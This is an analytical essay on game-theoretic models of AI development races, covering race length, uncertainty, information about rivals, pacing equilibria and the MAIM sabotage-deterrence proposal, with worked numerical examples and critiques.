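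The expected arrival date can also affect the actual one. If a forecast of AGI in three years persuades two governments to race, AGI may arrive in two years instead. *To Regulate or Not*, a 2020 journal article, observes more generally that believing in an AI race can cause one.

### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), the preprint of that article, examines how the length of a race should affect regulation. Teams earn income in every round and compete for a large final prize. A safe team pays for precautions. A careless team avoids this cost and works *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Teams tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate their best strategy.

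In a short race, the income from each round is negligible compared with the prize. If every team is careless, they win prizes *s* times as fast but keep only a fraction 1 − *r* of them on average, so the teams as a group do better with safety if *r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But a careless team takes the whole prize from a safe one, so safe behaviour beats carelessness only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

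In a long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and the thresholds no longer depend on the advantage of speed. They depend on the income from each round, the cost of precautions and the chance that somebody catches a careless team. The table uses *s* = 1.5, an income of 4 per round shared by two teams, and precautions that cost each safe team 1. Nobody monitors the teams in the long race.

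| | Teams as a group gain from safety if *r* exceeds | Safer strategies beat carelessness if *r* exceeds | Problem when *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short race | 0.33 | 0.78 | Too little caution |
| Long race | 0.50 | 0.25 | Too much caution |

In the long race, the safer strategy is to start out safe and then copy the rival's last move. If the risk of disaster is 40% in both races, a regulator would need to enforce precautions in the short race and encourage risk-taking in the long one. More competitors make safe behaviour harder to sustain in the short race, and with five teams instead of two, it prevails only if *r* is above 0.94.

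Han and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know only whether the race is short or long, not the exact date. But whether a race counts as short also depends on the size of the prize. In their main example, the prize is 10,000, which equals the income from 2,500 rounds. A prize ten times as large would equal the income from 25,000 rounds. A prize as large as a decisive strategic advantage could therefore create the incentives of a short race even when the goal is distant.

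The model also assumes that a team caught being careless loses that round's income but can still win the prize, which makes monitoring useless in a short race. Inspectors who could disqualify the team would change the incentives however short the race was.

The case for more risk-taking in a long race is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the competing teams earn. They also test disasters that hurt competitors, but leave out the cost to everyone else. Their model fixes the number of rounds, so an accident can't delay the race by damaging public trust. Its large population of teams that imitate each other is also more like an industry than like two rival governments.

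### Uncertainty about what superintelligence requires

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when pausing work on superintelligence would be in the interest of each of two states. They assume that if a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses avoids that risk but is less likely to win. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and in the starkest version of the model, losing without one is worth 0.

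How much racing improves a state's odds depends on technological uncertainty, written σ. When σ is low, states know what capability superintelligence requires, and a small advantage nearly decides the race. Chance matters more as σ rises. If two states are equally capable and one races while the other pauses, the racing state wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)).

Suppose a catastrophe costs as much as a safe win is worth. A win by racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average, and the states compare these options:

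| σ | Chance of winning by racing alone | Value of racing alone | Value of a mutual pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Each state would break a mutual pause at the lower level of uncertainty, but neither would at the higher level. When σ is 0.1, the pause is stable only if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 1.59 times the value of a safe win. When σ is 0.2, that threshold falls to 0.76. Making victory less decisive has a similar effect. If σ stays at 0.1 but the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the threshold is 0.81.

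A mutual pause is harder to sustain when one state is ahead. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 73% of the time if both states chose the same policy. The leader would keep to a mutual pause if the loss from a catastrophe were greater than 0.39, but the follower would do so only if it were greater than 2.79. If the loss were 1, the follower would race, and the leader would then do better to race as well.

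The paper describes σ partly as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In the equations, however, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures only how reliably an advantage leads to victory. Doubt about whether superintelligence will ever arrive could have a different effect, which the model can't show. A state that "pauses" can still win, so a pause is closer to the RAND model's baseline development than to a complete halt.

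Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more plausible because states increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but the threshold for a stable pause depends on the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning. If governments also now expect more from superintelligence, that ratio may not have risen.

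This model gives states a single choice, so it can't directly compare superintelligence arriving in two years with superintelligence arriving in twenty. The authors expect that in a longer game, pausing would make sense until a state had less to gain from further safety work than from getting ahead of its rival. Their equations also suggest that if states learned what superintelligence requires as they came closer to building it, σ would fall, and two evenly matched states would find a mutual pause harder to sustain.

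## How knowledge of a rival's position changes the incentive to race

A state can be more careful if it learns its rival is far behind, but may cut corners to stay ahead if it learns the rival is close. Better observability could therefore ease or intensify a race. The RAND model can't show which, because its two countries start with equal chances and have nothing to learn about each other's position.

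### A race with a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowledge of a rival's position affects safety when each competitor chooses only once. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

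A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety. When µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by giving up a little more than half of its safety. When µ is 4, a team that drops every precaution makes up only a quarter of the capability range.

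Suppose two teams compete, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster. A team that lowered its safety by a small amount ε would raise its chance of winning by ε/2. But it would also make disaster more likely in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, so it gains nothing. For other values, each team's safety level is µ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.

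Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), where *x* is that capability. With *e* = 1, a team at 1.6 chooses 0.8, while a team at 0.4, which will probably lose, chooses 0.2. The overall risk of disaster is 33%.

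If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends only on the capability gap between the teams. The follower can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. With a gap of 0.3, a leader at full safety (1) would lose to a follower that chose 0.6. The leader can secure the win by lowering its own safety to 0.3, because the follower would then have to go below zero, but this creates a 70% chance of disaster. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk of disaster is 42%.

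The formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the top two rows because close races are more common than races between two weak teams. When µ = 2, the winner's safety under private knowledge falls below 0.2 only if both teams have capabilities below 0.4, which happens 4% of the time. Under public knowledge, it falls below 0.2 whenever the teams' capabilities are within 0.2 of each other, which happens 19% of the time. Two strong teams that would have been careful under private knowledge cut their precautions because they can see how close they are.

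The bottom row shows that this can reverse. When capability matters this little, even the strongest team takes large risks if it can't see its rival. Lower enmity also makes a follower that knows it is behind more willing to accept defeat, so a leader can be twice as safe as it could be with the same lead at *e* = 1.

The benefit of ignorance also depends on the number of teams. With five teams instead of two, and with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60% if no team knows anything and about 67% in the other two cases.

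### When the better competitor can lose

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but lets luck decide some races between two states. The decisiveness parameter, *m*, controls how reliably a lead brings victory. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. High decisiveness corresponds to low σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

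This differs from a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns how much the winner gains and enters the model through enmity. Enmity is high if the states are bitter rivals or if losing would badly damage a state's security.

Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge now depends on *m*. In the paper's main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6.

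Two states that know they are level respond strongly to decisiveness, *m*. When *m* is 20, a state that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about five percentage points, but when *m* is 2 the same cut adds only half a point, so the state has much less reason to take the risk. A state that doesn't know its rival's position must allow for the rival being far ahead or far behind, in which case a small cut rarely changes the result. Its behaviour therefore changes more slowly as *m* falls, and weak states keep taking large risks.

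Secrecy also loses its advantage in this example as *m* grows without bound. The model then turns into the one by Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% at these values whether knowledge is private or public. Secrecy therefore helps in this example only in races that are quite decisive but still leave some room for luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret decisiveness (*m*) partly as a reflection of the stage of research. Early on, nobody knows which efforts will pay off, so *m* is low and openness helps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could finish a bomb, and it then spent heavily to build it faster. It also went ahead with the first nuclear test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might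 ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable.

On this reading, the advice for AI may have changed since the paper appeared. The paper warned against hype about rapid progress and cited a survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of AI surpassing humans at all job tasks by 2060. Many forecasts are now much earlier, so the race may be entering the stage at which seeing a close rival is dangerous. But a near date doesn't make a race decisive. DeepSeek's R1 showed that a developer with much less infrastructure can come close to the leaders, and nobody knows exactly what fully automated research will require.

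The paper also sorts four historical cases by what the competitors knew and how far apart they were or believed themselves to be:

| | Close rival | Distant rival |
|---|---|---|
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |
| Private capabilities | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race of the 1950s: high risk |

The space race is a good example of how learning a rival's position can change the incentive to race. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States tried to launch a satellite that December and failed, then succeeded in January 1958.

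The missile race fits less well, because most of the American build-up came after the United States learned that there was no missile gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented the build-up, but by their own figures the United States had only 40 long-range missiles when it learned this in 1961 and over 1,000 by 1965. South Africa built its bombs in secret without provoking a race, but it had no close competitor trying to build one first. The cases also show more about how hard states competed than about how many precautions they skipped.

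Both models assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but AI developers who finish second also train and run dangerous systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, overall safety falls in all three information conditions, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If the winner and loser affect the risk equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about anyone's capability choose safety levels up to 45% lower.

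A close rival isn't always more dangerous than a distant one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race that unfolds over time, in which a moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Between bitter enemies, a larger gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. An intelligence report that such an enemy is far behind would therefore be less reassuring than one might expect.

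### Races in which rivals can respond

Teams in these one-choice games cannot react to each other's choices. Suppose two equally capable teams with *e* = 1 both start at full safety, so each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99 and its rival can't react, it wins for certain and its expected payoff rises to 0.99. But if the rival sees the cut and can match it before the race ends, the odds are even again and each team's expected payoff is 0.495. A team that foresees this has no reason to make the cut.

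Being able to respond to each other could also lead both teams to lower their safety. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which one team lowers its safety slightly, the other follows, and they continue until they reach the dangerous equilibrium. Visibility restrains the teams if they anticipate each other's responses, but it starts the ratchet if they only react to the last move.

In the laboratory race described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their own risk of a setback. All else being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Participants who were behind were also more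 inclined to take risks than those who were ahead.

These results came from exploratory analysis, after the study's planned hypotheses had failed. For example, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. Every pair played under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the opponent's moves would have made people more careful. But it does suggest that players respond to recklessness with recklessness of their own. A threat of retaliation requires this response, which also drives the ratchet.

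In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two forward-looking firms each choose a speed from zero to one at every moment. The safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* below one. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

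If the disaster rate above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs determine what can happen:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because racing is worth more to both of them.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing together and keeping to a safe pace together are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not, because a leader would do better to slow down even if its rival didn't.

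Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits, provided the leader isn't too far above the threshold. Once the firms are level, they follow the threshold together. A close rival has a very different role here than in the one-choice games, because firms that draw level can settle into mutual restraint.

To continue the earlier example, suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 12% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and safety advances half as fast as capabilities can. The cutoffs are then disaster rates of 3% and 6% a year.

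### How long an advance can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide its new capabilities from its rival for a fixed lag, until it deploys them. Each firm keeps to the safe pace unless it detects cheating, in which case it races forever. A firm that cheats can race undetected for the whole lag. If *g* is one half, a five-month lag lets it build a lead worth two and a half months of full-speed progress, which it keeps after its rival responds.

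In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. Using the rates above and firms that discount future profits by 10% a year, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Annual disaster rate above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | No lag is short enough |
| 3.5% | 2.5 years |
| 4% | 5.4 years |
| 5% | 14 years |
| 6% or more | Any lag |

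The limit rises with the danger because the race that follows detection also endangers the side that cheated. These lags shrink as the race speeds up. If every rate in the example, including the discount rate, were ten times as high, the limit would be three months at a disaster rate of 35% and six and a half months at 40%. A rival that needs five months to learn of an advance, as in the earlier example of delayed release and testing, would be too slow in the first case and fast enough in the second.

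Joint racing also remains an equilibrium however long or short the lag is, so transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. In the model, a new capability earns no money and creates no danger until its firm deploys it. That assumption is doubtful for AI research, because laboratories use unreleased models to build their successors.

The players are firms that care only about profit. If one pulled ahead, the other would lose some income but not its independence. Governments might fear a rival's victory more than these firms do, which would make cheating more tempting. Governments might also care about the people a disaster would kill, whom the firms ignore.

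Faster news isn't always better, even when rivals can respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider firms that can stop developing but can never start again. Each learns of the other's stop after a random delay and suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. In their example, the risk of disaster is very high and each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the model's unit of time is a year, the results depend on the average delay as follows:

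- With a delay longer than about 2.3 years, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, though so is racing until disaster.
- With a delay between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- With a delay shorter than about seven months, it pays a rational firm to stop first, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

When news of a rival's halt arrives moderately fast, each firm loses little by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Very fast news solves this problem because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately. A government that improved its intelligence from poor to fair could therefore make a mutual halt harder to reach, at least where trust is this low and a halt is permanent. States that can resume development at any time, as they could after most pauses, have less to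 lose by stopping first.

### Position and conduct

The one-choice and continuing games disagree less than they seem to, because their players see different things. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* see a rival's position before making a choice they can't revise, so they can judge how much they could gain from a small cut in safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see what a rival is doing while they can still respond, so they can take away what it gains by cutting safety.

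States can currently see more of each other's position than of each other's conduct. Released models show roughly who is ahead, but not how carefully a laboratory tests its systems or how fast its internal research is moving. States therefore know enough to feel the pressure of a close race, but too little to deter each other from speeding up. Kreps's case for transparency is stronger for audits and training activity, which reveal conduct, than for test results that only show who is ahead.

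The hidden part of a rival's position may grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether laboratories would release models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside companies and report on models before deployment, which would shorten the lag before outsiders learn about them. METR's study of Anthropic came close to this, but it was published after a delay of months and has no Chinese counterpart.

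*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a more modest first step, in which a laboratory discloses how it governs itself but not what its models can do. A rival wouldn't learn from this how close the race is. But it wouldn't learn of a secret acceleration either, so the disclosures would do little to support mutual restraint unless they covered the pace of research.

A continuing game is the better description while progress is gradual and each new model is one of many. Developers can then change their pace repeatedly, and a state that misses one advance can respond to the next. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined, although Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce it. Their remarks fit a coordination problem better than a prisoner's dilemma, but such remarks are easy to make and don't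 commit any government.

The one-choice games become more realistic as a decisive moment approaches. A laboratory that hands its research over to AI may set off a transition lasting only a few months. In Gan's 18-month example, a five-month lag near the end would hide more than half of the advance. A rival that responded only after that lag would be responding to a move that had already decided the race.

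Deterrence depends on the size of the prize as well as on speed. If winning brings a decisive strategic advantage, even prompt detection won't deter racing unless rivals can respond before the leader gains that advantage. Retaliation still has some deterrent value after the leader has pulled ahead if the lead brings only temporary profits or a modest military edge.

A rival must also be able to retaliate. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have the same top speed, so either can respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating too. China has far less AI compute than the United States, so it might detect an American acceleration promptly but be unable to match it. Keeping the United States to a safe pace would then require a threat other than a faster Chinese programme, such as sabotage.

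## Deterring a rival's project by threatening sabotage

A state that can't match its rival's speed may still be able to slow the rival down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence based on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance, and each would refrain from making such a bid because it expected the others to carry out the threat.

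Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. A state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. They would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI, so they have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to go as planned. They also have the means, because the leading AI projects depend on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with lax security. A government that understands this should expect a bid for dominance to fail, and should prefer to negotiate.

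Sabotage could range from covert interference with training to cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The proposal arranges these on an escalation ladder, so that a state starts with mild measures and moves up only if its rival continues. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to discuss where their limits lie, agree on ways to verify each other's AI work and avoid hardening their AI facilities in ways that would alarm others. They call the attacks preemption, although most would be preventive by RAND's definition.

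MAIM makes demanding assumptions about timing and observability:

- Both sides can recognise a dangerous stage of development. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research that produces successive generations of stronger AI.
- This stage lasts long enough for a rival to interrupt it.
- The rival's intelligence is good enough to tell a recursion from ordinary AI work.

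It also assumes that a lead would be decisive, since a state that could accept coming second would have little reason to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question this because China is only months behind the United States. A reply below their article points out that if development accelerates, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. Gan's model of the transition shows the same effect.

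### Whether there would be time to act

Sabotage can stop a recursion only if detection, decision and action together take less time than the recursion does. For example, a state that needs six weeks to detect and confirm a recursion, two to decide what to do and two to act can stop only a recursion that lasts more than ten weeks. The deadline may come even earlier, if the leader's AI becomes good enough to protect the project before the recursion ends.

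| Length of recursion | Time to spare | Longest detection time that would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | None: the response comes eight weeks too late | None: deciding and acting alone take four weeks |
| Three months (13 weeks) | Three weeks | Nine weeks |
| One year (52 weeks) | 42 weeks | 48 weeks |

Climbing an escalation ladder takes longer. If detection takes six weeks and each step takes four, including time to see whether the rival stops, a three-month recursion leaves time for one step and a one-year recursion leaves time for eleven. A state with time for only one step has to choose between a mild attack that may achieve little and a severe one that may start a war. However, successful sabotage would slow the recursion and leave more time for the next step.

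Detection may also come late because progress is slow at first. In Gan's model, the first half of the capability scale takes five-sixths of the time. If a recursion followed the same path and outsiders noticed nothing until it was halfway up the scale, a one-year recursion would leave them less than nine weeks to decide and act. A three-month recursion would leave about two weeks, which is too short in this example.

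Governments could respond faster by preparing and approving attacks in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber units to prepare such attacks as part of their normal work. If preparation cut the time needed to decide and act from four weeks to one, a three-month recursion would leave six weeks to spare. But officials would have less time to discover that a warning was false.

Analysts disagree about how long a recursion would last. David Abecassis warns in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that it might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days or weeks. They reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, but they don't name the projections.

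The AI Futures Project's work on the transition period, including the illustrative 18 months that Gan uses, broadly fits their range but doesn't rule out a transition shorter than six months. These estimates stop at AI that surpasses top human experts, and superintelligence would take longer. At the other extreme, philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a "fast takeoff" of minutes, hours or days, as Jason Ross Arnold recalls in AI Frontiers. This defines one possible scenario and doesn't show that most forecasters expect it.

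Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the projections, "months to years" is too wide a range to settle the dispute. A state that takes ten weeks to respond would have ample time to stop a recursion that lasts two years, but would be too late if it lasted only two months.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may fail to apply if AI takeoff is very fast or very slow. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China might miss a very fast takeoff, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead, so China would have no need to attack. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond.

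### Where a recursion begins

Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from research in which AI only assists people. An outsider would struggle to apply this distinction to Anthropic, where, according to METR's report, AI had sped up research while people still directed it. A foreign analyst would have to learn whether people or AI were choosing the experiments, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case.

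MIRI warns about "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. In this strategy, a state advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A laboratory could hand over coding to AI first, then the design of experiments, then the choice of research questions. By the time a recursion was undeniable, much of the response window might have passed.

Drawing the line at models capable of autonomous research would help only a little. As Abecassis points out, developers can improve a model's ability to do AI research without aiming to, because better general programming skills help too. Developers also struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

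Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for retaliation. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could prompt a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

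In both cases, the intruder knows that its action is hostile. An AI company that improves its research tools may not think it is approaching any line, and its own government may not know how far it has got. A ban on recursion would also require some companies, such as OpenAI, to give up a goal they have announced. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion.

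### What outsiders would have to observe

Arnold's article in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, describes four problems with observability. One is that chips and data centres are poor proxies for progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American analysts might conclude that it was racing ahead. They might also miss a powerful new design that needed no unusual hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this point directly, but they say that well-resourced states can obtain information from most laboratories because security is so lax. If so, spies could learn about algorithms as well as data centres. This helps China more than the United States, since Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate.

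Another problem is that a laboratory could make and use a breakthrough before its rivals had a clear picture of it. The reply is that a recursion is forecast to take months to years, though this is disputed, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it left too little time.

Arnold also expects development to be spread across many places. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, and some have several sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development is less centralised or needs less compute. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive only after the critical thresholds have passed. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger for the present, when the most advanced work still depends on data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily move them underground.

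Finally, espionage can itself cause escalation, since the rival may take it for theft and respond with secrecy or disinformation. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies will spy on AI projects anyway, since they need little excuse. The reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that stealing a model is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft would give the victim a strong reason to improve its security, which would make later monitoring harder.

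### What a warning would be worth

As in a search for hidden data centres, most warnings of a recursion could be false alarms. Suppose analysts believe there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Their methods detect 80% of real recursions but also raise an alarm in 10% of cases without one. In 1,000 such cases, the analysts would detect 40 of the 50 real recursions and raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 cases. Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or about 30%, would be correct.

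A second warning from an independent source with the same error rates would raise this figure to 77%. But getting it takes time, and in the three-month example the state has only three weeks to spare. The second warning would add much less if the rival had deceived both sources in the same way.

Whether a 30% chance is enough to act on depends on how decisive a lead would be. Suppose an attack would do the same expected harm whether or not the warning is right, mainly because it might start a war. If an attack always stopped a real recursion, it would be worth making only if the rival's success would be more than 3.4 times as bad as that harm. If it worked half the time, the threshold would be 6.8 times. Leaders who expected permanent domination might think the rival's success would be bad enough to pass both thresholds, while someone who agreed with Fearon that nuclear deterrence will survive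 AGI would probably think it would pass neither.

Analysts can also miss a recursion. In the same example, ten of the 865 cases in which they raise no alarm, or about 1.2%, are recursions. A government that feared for its survival might not accept even that risk, especially if it had to accept it again every few months. Arnold warns that such fears could reinforce each other, because a state that expects its rival to strike on uncertain evidence has a reason to strike first.

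### Threats meant to win transparency

Inspections could reduce these errors, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular. A state can't convincingly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a red line unless it can see whether the rival has crossed it, but it would need a convincing threat to get the access that would let it see. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. Abecassis notes that states have good reason to resist this kind of blackmail, and that anyone who gained access through it would have to check the results very carefully.

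Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can start with states' own spying and sabotage, which agreed verification could later supplement. They doubt that governments would quickly accept inspections without a strong reason, and think the danger of sabotage would provide one.

This avoids the circularity if rough intelligence is enough to make a rough threat believable. A state could also tie its threat to something it can observe, such as a refusal to let inspectors in. But a refusal is weak evidence of a recursion, just as Iraq's secrecy was weak evidence of weapons. A company might keep inspectors out only to protect its trade secrets, so a state that carried out such a threat could punish a project that posed no danger.

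Abecassis would prefer a red line at an earlier and more visible stage, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Deterrence would then prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, but it would also delay some of its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier red lines with wider safety margins, but they rely on transparency measures to support those lines. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to observe without a rival's help.

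An earlier line would make the timing condition much easier to meet. Large data centres take a long time to build, so a state that spotted a forbidden site early in construction could have a year or more for its ten-week response, even if the recursion itself lasted only two weeks.

Crossing such a line, however, proves much less about a rival's intentions. Most large data centres serve ordinary customers, so a threat to risk war over one would be hard to believe. Both countries already have many large data centres, so a limit below the present level would require them to give up something they have, which is usually harder than persuading a state not to start. A higher limit would avoid this, but governments would have to keep lowering it as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous system.

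### Whether the threat would deter

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubt that MAIM's threats are credible. Mazarr summarises their critique in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before an attack could also prevent it, so a confident leader might respond to the threat by hurrying. The researchers fear that both sides would study each other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, resulting in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

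An attacker might not need to hit every target. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to concentrate on the projects that seem most dangerous, and think AI supply chains are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. But choosing a few targets requires better intelligence than attacking all of them, because the attacker has to know where the dangerous work is happening.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, but according to MIRI it probably affected only 11% of those it could have. AI developers can often go back to a version of their model saved before an attack. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Even physical attacks had not halted development in any exercise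 Abecassis had seen, though the sample was small. A delay could still be useful if the state behind the sabotage used the time to catch up or reach an agreement.

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues argue that a state might continue developing AI even if it believed the threat of sabotage, because stopping and being attacked would have essentially the same result, the loss of its programme. Suppose success is worth 10 points to a state, stopping alone is worth 0 and a failed attempt is worth −1. If the state expects sabotage to succeed 80% of the time, continuing is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, which is better than stopping. Sabotage would have to succeed more than about 91% of the time to deter it.

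Sabotage would not need to succeed as often if stopping brought the state some benefit. If the rival agreed to stop as well, and the state valued that agreement at 4 points, the required success rate would be only about 55%. Delaney thinks such an offer is likely, because a China worried enough to attack American AI projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects. Hendrycks and Khoja's narrower red line has a similar effect, because a state that gave up only recursion could keep the rest of its AI programme, which an attack might destroy.

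Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which they say works because of seven features. They find that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line, visible attacks, clear attribution and a shared understanding of how deterrence works. They are unsure about the other three: whether the ability to retaliate survives a first strike, whether retaliation succeeds and whether states keep control of their weapons.

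Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution, since states would attack a dangerous project before it could harm them. This answers some of the comparison, but not the concerns about red lines, visibility and shared understanding. Their reply also fits poorly with their claim that early attacks can show a rival where the line is, because a victim that doesn't know who attacked, or mistakes sabotage for a technical fault, will not learn this from the attack.

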